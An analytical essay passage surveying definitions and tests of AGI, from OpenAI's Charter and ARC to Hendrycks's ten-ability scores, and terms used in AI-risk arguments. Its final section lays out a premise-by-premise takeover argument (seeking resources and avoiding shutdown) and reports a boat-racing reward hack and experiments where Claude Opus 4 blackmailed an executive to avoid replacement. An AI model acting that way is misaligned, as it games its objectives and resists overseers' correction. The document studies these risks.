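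The word "autonomous" excludes software that needs a person to direct every step, even if it helps one lawyer do the work of ten and makes a great deal of money. Goertzel and Pennachin had used the word for a system's control over itself, but in the Charter it more naturally means how much a system can do without supervision. OpenAI did not specify how much autonomy counts as "highly" autonomous.

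The phrase "economically valuable" ties the definition to the labour market. It leaves out much of what people use their intelligence for, such as comforting a friend, and it is unclear whether planning a battle counts. It also includes much physical work, because hospitals and building firms pay for it. Whether a system without a body could outperform humans at "most" of this work depends on whether "most" is measured in jobs, hours or wages, which the Charter does not specify.

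The work that people pay for also changes as machines improve. Employers once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, but that work lost most of its market value when electronic computers could do it cheaply. Someone applying the Charter has to decide whether to use the economy of 2018 or the economy at the time of the assessment. If they use the later economy, automation could keep removing the jobs that machines do best from the work being counted.

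The Charter also requires a machine to *outperform* people, while Gubrud required only that it be usable in their place. A machine that did a job exactly as well as a person at a tenth of the cost could start the arms race Gubrud described, but it would meet OpenAI's standard only if being cheaper counts as performing better.

### Who could define the word

In the research community, anyone could propose a definition of AGI, and colleagues could ignore it. The editors of the 2006 book wanted the name to draw attention to neglected work. They also had a commercial interest. Springer's author notes describe Goertzel as leading a team in the "development and commercialization" of AGI technology at his company Novamente. But nobody else's rights or duties depended on how he defined it.

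A company that makes AGI its mission has more at stake. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", and the goal of building systems that could do most of the world's paid work helped it justify asking for them. The company also judges its own progress towards that goal. It said its primary duty was to humanity, but it gave no one outside the company a say in whether a system met the definition.

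OpenAI has also varied its wording. Later in April 2018, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark (2018), told Congress that the company's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on OpenAI's website, has defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops both autonomy and economic value. The Charter uses the abbreviation "AGI" twelve times. Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), uses it only twice and does not define it. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but that does little to protect against a change in what AGI means if the company no longer defines it.

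Tech Policy Press' *The myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. The Charter's definition does suit a company that might one day sell the work its systems do. But Gubrud, who was arguing for arms control, also defined AGI by the work it could replace, so an economic definition is weak evidence of a commercial motive. OpenAI's ability to choose, apply and change the definition is a stronger reason for suspicion.

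In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) objected to the goal itself, calling a smarter-than-human machine that can "do it all" a dream and not a technology. His objection applies better to a machine that solves all problems than to AGI as the Charter defines it, which only has to outperform humans at most paid work.

### Barkett's study of two chief executives

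In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett of Columbia University examined how AI companies describe the future they are building. Barkett borrowed the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" from the sociology of science. It means a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions promote in public, and that can make one path for a technology seem like the only one. Researchers had mostly used the idea to study governments. Barkett applied it to two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words), by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

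A close reading of the essays found four shared habits of argument:

- **Disclaiming the role of prophet and then prophesying.** Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict that AI could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan.
- **Making AI's arrival seem inevitable.** Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if it were simply next in line.
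- **Admitting risks without changing the conclusion.** Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, then turns to the "tremendous" upside.
- **Making the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business.** Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean either the company or humanity.

Barkett argues that personal habits alone would not lead two rivals with different styles and attitudes to risk to write such similar essays, and concludes that the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this kind of vision. The essays are similar, but this is weak evidence for the cause. Amodei used to work at OpenAI, so a shared background could explain some of the resemblance. He also says at the start of his essay that he is describing a world where everything goes right, so its optimism is a poor guide to how Anthropic talks about AI in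 general. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may have played a part, and had no comparable company in a different position to test the explanation against. Barkett also did not examine whether readers believed the essays.

The study is also weaker evidence about the term "AGI" than its subject suggests. Altman's essay is best known for forecasting superintelligence, possibly within "a few thousand days", as the journalist Chris Morris reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024). In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that he dislikes the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and burdened with hype. He prefers "powerful AI", which he defines at much greater length than the Charter defines AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks,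 and could run as millions of copies. The new term is clearer, but its definition still comes from the head of a company building the technology.

Barkett recommends public forums where AI companies would have to present their interests as commercial and others could challenge the companies' account of the future. Barkett does not settle who would take part or how the forums would work when even the developers are unsure what their systems will be able to do.

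## How definitions of AGI are turned into tests

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI but includes no test for whether a system meets the definition. An operational definition specifies how to measure whether a term applies. Researchers have written several for general intelligence, but they disagree about what to measure, how to turn the results into a score, and how high the score has to be.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

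Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later tried to define intelligence with an equation. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began with the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They described every possible test as an exchange in which an agent acts and, after each action, receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best strategy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent player would change strategy after noticing that the coins were biased.

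An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect across all such environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
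- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the weighted sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

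An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justified giving simpler environments more weight with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

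The chess computer Deep Blue does badly on this measure because chess is a fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. The scale has no pass mark and runs from an agent that acts at random up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank, but suspected it might not be very high. They replied to Searle's Chinese room argument that understanding mattered to them only if it changed measurable performance, in which case the formula already accounted for it.

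Nobody can compute the formula exactly. Finding an environment's Kolmogorov complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. There are also infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter answered that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compared intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They argued that it is better to define the ideal and then approximate it, for example by trying an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

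The reference machine is a more serious problem. In a programming language with a built-in command for chess, chess would take only a few bits to describe, and Deep Blue's score would rise. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They proposed using only very simple machines and expected the differences to be small for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant solution. The measure therefore still depends on a human choice, although it was designed to be free of any human point of view. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to using Occam's razor to set the weights, but welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments.

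### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a more practical measure, the "employment test", which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote. A program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the score is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test is easier to pass than the definition in OpenAI's Charter in one way, because acceptable work is enough, while the Charter requires machines to outperform people. It is harder in another way, because the Charter covers only "most" economically valuable work.

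DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman later suggested a "modern Turing test" in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million.

The usual objection to economic tests is that a product can make money without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which can generate billions of dollars. This is a strong objection to Suleyman's test, which a narrow trading program could pass with some luck. It is weaker against Nilsson's, because no narrow product can do a large share of all jobs. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear market value. They partly answer this themselves by noting that creative people produce books and films that sell, and that emotional intelligence may help someone run a company, so an economic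 measure may count these abilities indirectly.

Another weakness of Nilsson's score is that it counts only whole jobs, though most jobs consist of many tasks. A machine that could do nine-tenths of every job but not the last tenth would score zero, even though it could put many people out of work. Counting tasks instead of jobs would avoid this, but someone would have to divide each job into tasks and decide how much each task counts.

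### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Morris and colleagues base their grid of AGI levels on human percentiles instead of economic value. To count as a "Competent", "Expert" or "Virtuoso" AGI, a system must reach the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, respectively, on most cognitive tasks. It must also be able to learn new skills and request help when needed. The ability to do physical tasks would make a system more general, but no level requires it.

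The grid isn't yet a test, because Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or specify how many a system has to pass. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 85. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means 80%, but not if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything. They also wanted testers to keep adding tasks. A system would not reach a level if testers found things that people can typically do but the system cannot do adequately.

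The comparison with humans is stricter than it looks because each task has its own comparison group of skilled people. A Competent AGI has to translate as well as the median translator, program as well as the median programmer, and so on through most cognitive tasks. No person can do this, so the standard is closer to the combined ability of many specialists than to the ability of one person.

A rating can also depend on who operates the system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it produced better pictures than most people can draw. But they thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users found it too hard to write the instructions that got the best results.

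In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a more detailed procedure. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and a large sample of adults, keeping the tasks private so that no system could have trained on them. An independent party would audit the tasks and the results. For each faculty, testers would report the percentage of the adults that each system outperforms.

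This gives a profile of ten percentiles and no overall score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They don't say which profile would make a system an AGI.

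Far fewer people are above the median in all ten faculties than in any one of them. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but a person with this "average" profile would still be unusually well-rounded.

Burnell and colleagues admit that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They add that researchers still need to show how a weakness in one faculty affects a system's work in the real world.

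### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Percentile scores measure what a system can do at the time of the test. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) argues that these scores mix the capacity to learn with exposure to the material. An adult can fail a test on an unfamiliar subject without being unintelligent. An AI system may likewise fail because it hasn't seen the material, or pass because the answers were in its training data. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this happened, because they can't see the data.

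François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, had built a definition around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task, either with training data or by programming in knowledge about it. High skill therefore says little about intelligence unless we know what it cost. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across some range of tasks, taking into account:

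- what it knew at the start
- how much experience it had
- how different the new tasks were from what it had already met.

If one system learns a game from three examples and another needs three million to play equally well, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent.

Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds. He compared general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, even in places where humans did not evolve, but could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is also less general than it feels. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. Chollet concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can meaningfully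 test.

A fair test then needs tasks for which people and machines start with similar knowledge. Chollet drew on the theory of Core Knowledge from developmental psychology, according to which humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and geometry. He wanted puzzles that used only these assumptions and needed no language or schooling. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

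An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, which can be compared with human results. The test was useful for showing what models could not do. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of the ARC puzzles, says the first version was hard for the best models for several years. When newer models neared the maximum score, its makers released ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which humans find easy.

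However, the share of puzzles solved measures skill, which Chollet had distinguished from intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. A developer can also train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and Chollet had warned that this kind of training can raise skill without raising intelligence. *PotARCin* tests whether a model that solves a puzzle has learnt the rule by checking whether it can reuse the rule in closely related puzzles. Keeping the puzzles secret and reporting the cost of each solution help with these problems, but neither reveals how much relevant training a model has had.

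Others doubt the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet had already conceded much of this in his paper, where he claimed only that his definition would help researchers build better tests.

### The ten abilities in "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks and colleagues went back to psychologists' tests of people. They adapted their ten abilities, worth 10 points each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Only a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI. These are their results from October 2025, for two models that OpenAI has since replaced:

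| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain a scientific or historical fact | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a list just given | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
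| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that products can hide such gaps. A model that keeps a very long document in view during a conversation can seem to remember it, but this takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task involves weeks of accumulated experience. A model that makes up facts may also seem reliable if it can look up the correct ones.

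The list of abilities is narrower than the theory it comes from. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the two and notes that the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch, bodily movement, motor skill, motor speed and specialised knowledge. A system could therefore score 100% without knowing enough law to advise a client. They also treated two kinds of speed as one and split long-term memory, a single ability in the theory, into storage and retrieval. Because all ten abilities on their list have equal weight, long-term memory makes up a fifth of the score.

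Legg and Hutter had objected to this kind of test in 2007. They argued that an IQ test works on a person because we can assume the person isn't just a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions, whereas a machine might be, and might be almost useless at anything else. (Legg nevertheless later co-wrote both Google DeepMind proposals, which compare machines with people.) Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so examiners can reword questions and use the best tests available at the time. This deals with memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the ten abilities predict a machine's other abilities as well as they predict a person's. GPT-5's scores are a reason to doubt that they do, because it got full marks in mathematics but failed at remembering things from one day to the next, which people that good at mathematics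 can nearly always do.

A drawback of flexible questions is that different examiners may give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this and leave readers to decide whose grading is reasonable, so a contract that used the test would have to name the examiner.

### One profile under three scoring rules

Suppose that two systems take tests of ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. The first gets 95 in nine abilities and 1 in long-term memory. The second gets 70 in everything. There are at least three ways to combine the scores:

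| Rule | Nine scores of 95 and one of 1 | Ten scores of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.6 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) | 60.2 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 70 |

If the pass mark is 80, the first system passes on the plain average but fails on the geometric mean and the lowest score. If it is 50, the first system passes on both averages and fails only if every ability has to reach 50. The system with the memory gap ranks higher on the plain average, but the all-rounder ranks higher on the geometric mean and the lowest score.

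These rules differ in whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With a plain average, a system can make up for having no memory by excelling at mathematics. Requiring a minimum score on every ability prevents this. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a separate minimum for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and counts only the system's worst result within each family.

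The geometric mean is a compromise, but it is very sensitive to scores near zero, so testers would have to measure very weak abilities very precisely. If the first system's memory score rises from 1 to 10, its plain average rises by less than a point, while its geometric mean rises from 60.2 to 75.8. If the memory score falls to 0, the geometric mean is 0, however good the other nine scores are. The geometric mean would also not show the progress in the 2025 results. GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4, but both would get a geometric mean of zero because both scored zero for memory storage.

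Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about their own unweighted average. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Their pass mark of 100% avoids the problem, because a system can reach it only by getting full marks in everything. At that mark, all three rules produce the same result, as would any other set of weights. The choice of rule matters when someone uses a lower threshold, such as 90%, in a contract or a forecast.

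### Choices that remain open

Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Every definition that compares machines with people has to specify these, and most also have to combine several results.

- Which humans? Morris and colleagues use people with the skill in question, and Burnell and colleagues use adults with at least an upper secondary education. The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues has mastered all ten abilities, so many university graduates would presumably fall short. Nilsson's test needs someone to say what counts as acceptable work.
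- Which tasks? Nilsson's jobs include physical work, while the Google DeepMind proposals do not require it. Chollet tries to exclude acquired knowledge, which Hendrycks and colleagues test directly. Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer can simulate, but the reference machine determines how much each one counts.
- What tools may the system and the people use? Burnell and colleagues would test a whole AI system with its built-in tools, which they admit is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. They would give the human participants the same tools.
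- How many attempts does it get? A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will succeed at least once in three tries about 94% of the time, but will succeed three times in a row only about 22% of the time.
- How do the results combine, and what is a pass? Morris and colleagues leave the required share of tasks open, Burnell and colleagues decline to give a single score, and Hendrycks and colleagues take a plain average but require full marks.

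### Whether a convention is enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these choices express values. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and partly means that it is worth having. Defining AGI therefore means deciding which abilities are worth having in a machine, which is a social and political question as well as a technical one. Leaving out physical tasks, for example, implies that mental work is more important. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, they implied that arithmetic and sticking to facts, which the models did badly, were less important. Definitions can also influence what companies build, because researchers tend to work towards whatever the tests reward.

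One reply is that a definition of AGI can be just a convention. People who want to compare systems need a shared scale, and they can agree on one without claiming it captures what intelligence really is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "deflationary" view and find it at the beginning of the paper by Morris and colleagues, who wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

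Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the best scale for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. A scale for assessing risk, for instance, requires a judgement about which dangers matter most. They also point out that Morris and colleagues do not rely on convenience alone. Morris and colleagues want tests to include things that people value even when these are hard to measure, and they criticise Suleyman's test partly because an AI that pursues only profit might be dangerous. These may be good reasons, but they are value judgements, which a neutral convention would not need.

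In the published scores, GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten abilities and better in seven, so it ranks higher under any weighted average that gives some weight to at least one of those seven. People with very different values can agree on that comparison. They may disagree when each of two systems is better at something, as with the all-rounder and the system without a memory. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give memory compared with mathematics, and the people affected have good reason to care who decides if a legal duty or a payment depends on the answer.

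## Which terms arguments about AI risk have relied on

Arguments that AI is dangerous have usually relied on the terms "ultraintelligent machine", "superintelligence" and "AGI". These terms set different standards, and most of the arguments use only part of what their term requires. Such an argument does not need a test score, but its key term must keep the same meaning throughout.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

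People worried about machines taking over before they had a special name for such machines. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good had described this mechanism in 1959, and he called it an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile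 enough to tell them how to control it. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and the danger appears only in the proviso about docility.

Good's definition is much stricter than his argument requires. A machine that designed AI better than any engineer could start the process even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated the argument without relying on a single quantity called intelligence. His version requires only that some ability helps a system make successors with more of that ability, and that this ability is linked to others that people care about.

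The definition of "ultraintelligent" also doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose the second machine is 10 points better than the first on some scale, the third 5 points better than the second, the fourth 2.5 points better than the third, and so on. The improvements continue forever but never add up to more than 20 points. Good's conclusion depends on each improvement being about as easy to make as the last, or easier.

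### Bostrom and Russell on danger without consciousness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it was made of and whether it was conscious. He excluded the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a conversation with it. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, uses a similar but somewhat broader definition that allows for a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller minds. The book compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

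The core of the argument had appeared two years earlier. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He defended two theses about it:

- **Orthogonality.** More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant planner could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.
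- **Instrumental convergence.** Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that still exists next year, still has the same goal and has more resources will probably count more sand.

Neither thesis requires the machine to feel anything. Bostrom disliked another researcher's term for these intermediate goals, "AI drives", because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

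The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), reached the same conclusion about consciousness with a thought experiment. Someone analyses a program and finds that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program forms a plan that beats its opponent. Russell thought that learning the program will also be conscious when it runs should not change their prediction. His view is consistent with Searle's argument against strong AI.

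Russell traced the danger to how people give machines their goals. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Russell considered it a mistake to build machines that benefit people only if their objective is complete and correct. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine will pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, agrees that risk depends on capability rather than on consciousness itself. He argues that making a current system conscious without making it more intelligent would only produce "a conscious dumb AI". But he allows that consciousness could be indirectly connected to risk in two ways. It might make empathy possible, and so make a system safer. Or consciousness and very high intelligence might require the same kind of computation, in which case the most dangerous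 systems would all be conscious. Consciousness could also make a system more dangerous, because a system that can suffer may have grievances.

Competence and wrong goals may be enough to make a system dangerous, but the two theses do not show that its goals will be wrong. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. An optimist can therefore accept both theses and still expect companies to train well-behaved systems.

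### Four attempts to avoid "AGI"

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while preparing to make AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He needed a term for whatever might change the world enough to justify the funding. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) later pointed out that terms such as AGI imply that people should worry mostly about humanlike or very general systems, although a less general system might matter just as much.

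His longer definition gives three ways to qualify. AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most wages in 2016, at about the cost of human labour. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition. Fixing the year avoids a problem with OpenAI's Charter, which leaves unclear which year's economy counts. But the employment test describes what AI *could* do, so a laboratory's system might pass it before anything in society had changed. The Alignment Forum's entry on transformative AI nevertheless contrasts the term with AGI, on the grounds that "transformative AI" refers to effects.

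The comparison with the industrial revolution is also hard to apply before a transition happens, which is when someone trying to prevent a disaster needs it. The word "transformative" was confusing too, because people already used it for much smaller changes. Open Philanthropy published a note explaining that it was using the word for something far larger than what people usually call "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

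Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the molecular assemblers that worried Gubrud, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people imagined advanced AI as a single agent with long-term goals. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources, and one of the tasks is developing new services. To plan a railway, for example, one service might propose routes, a second might look for faults in them, and people would choose. Together the services could do anything an AGI could, without any single system needing goals beyond its current task. Automated research could still improve them quickly, as Good had expected.

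Drexler's term separates broad ability from agency, which "AGI" tends to conflate. But it is vague about where a service ends and an agent begins. "Run my company for a year" is a service, and a customer may well prefer it to a hundred smaller services that each need supervising. Drexler recognised that people could build agents from services, so his proposal describes a safer way to build AI but doesn't show that companies will choose it.

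Amodei chose the term "powerful AI", described earlier, to avoid the hype and science-fiction associations of "AGI". He summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and used the term again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about AI's dangers. His definition includes many independent copies of the system, which makes it more useful for discussing those dangers than most definitions of AGI, because one genius in a computer is a much smaller threat than a country of them. However, Amodei did not specify which fields are "relevant" or how to tell whether a machine is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. The definition also omits the system's goals, on which the danger largely depends.

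In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and distinguishes it from useful AI tools. This let people support a ban without opposing medical software or agreeing on whether chatbots are already AGI.

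The statement's definition of superintelligence would be hard to use as a trigger for a ban on development, because the ban has to apply before anyone has built a superintelligence and the definition describes how the finished system performs. An inspector would need something else to measure in a half-trained model. The statement also doesn't say who would judge whether there is scientific consensus or public support. A law would need these details, though a petition can do without them.

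### A takeover argument, premise by premise

A simple version of the takeover argument, based on Bostrom's two theses, has four premises. If all four are true, people could lose control to a machine.

| Premise | Needs generality? | Needs autonomy? | Needs strategic skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build a system that pursues a goal for long periods without step-by-step direction. | No | Yes | No |
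| 2. That goal conflicts with what people want. | No | No | No |
| 3. The system works out that it would do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. | Some | No | Yes |
| 4. It can get both, even though people try to stop it. | Some | Yes | Yes, more than its opponents have |

A very narrow system can have a wrong goal. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which boats also score points by hitting targets. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The program satisfied the second premise and arguably, for the length of a game, the first. It was harmless because it could affect only the game and had no information about anything else.

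The third premise requires a system to know about more than its task. A chess program protects its king but not its power supply, because it has no information about anything beyond the game. A system that plans to avoid being switched off needs some idea of what it is, who runs it and what they intend. This takes some breadth, but much less than most definitions of AGI require. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, language models handled e-mail for an invented company and learned that an executive with a secret affair was about to have them replaced. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, the experiments show that a system can connect its replacement with its goal, and act on the connection, while falling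 well short of a demanding standard for AGI such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

An AI that wants resources would need a further reason to attack people. According to *Why We Need Friendly AI*, it would treat humans as a threat because it would recognise that they do not want it to use their resources for its purposes. This assumes that the system cannot get enough by trading or asking, and that a fight is worth the risk of losing. These assumptions are more plausible for a goal with no limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, than for a goal the system can soon finish.

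The fourth premise is the most demanding, and the choice between "AGI" and "superintelligence" matters most for it. A well-educated adult cannot take over the world, so a single machine that only matched one probably couldn't either, even if it scored 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A perfect score isn't necessary either. In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, research and making money. A machine with several of these could be dangerous even if it was very bad at other tasks, such as reading maps, because it could pay people to do them. Superintelligence by Bostrom's definition would certainly be enough, but the premise requires only that the machine has an advantage over the people trying to stop it and no weakness that they can exploit in time. Many copies working together might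 have that advantage even if each was only as able as a person.

Some writers on AI risk have recognised that danger could come before full generality. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether major changes would begin with superhuman skill in only a few fields. According to the non-profit AI and Faith, Russell expected "partially superintelligent" systems to raise many of the same issues as general ones.

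Other dangers don't depend on any of the four premises, because a person supplies the goal and the plan. VanRullen distinguishes this kind of misuse from misalignment, where the danger comes from the system itself. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used models trained on DNA to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These models are not general, since they cannot write an e-mail or plan a holiday. Their developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, and an attacker would also need a laboratory and the skill to use it. But AI could help someone make biological weapons without being AGI.

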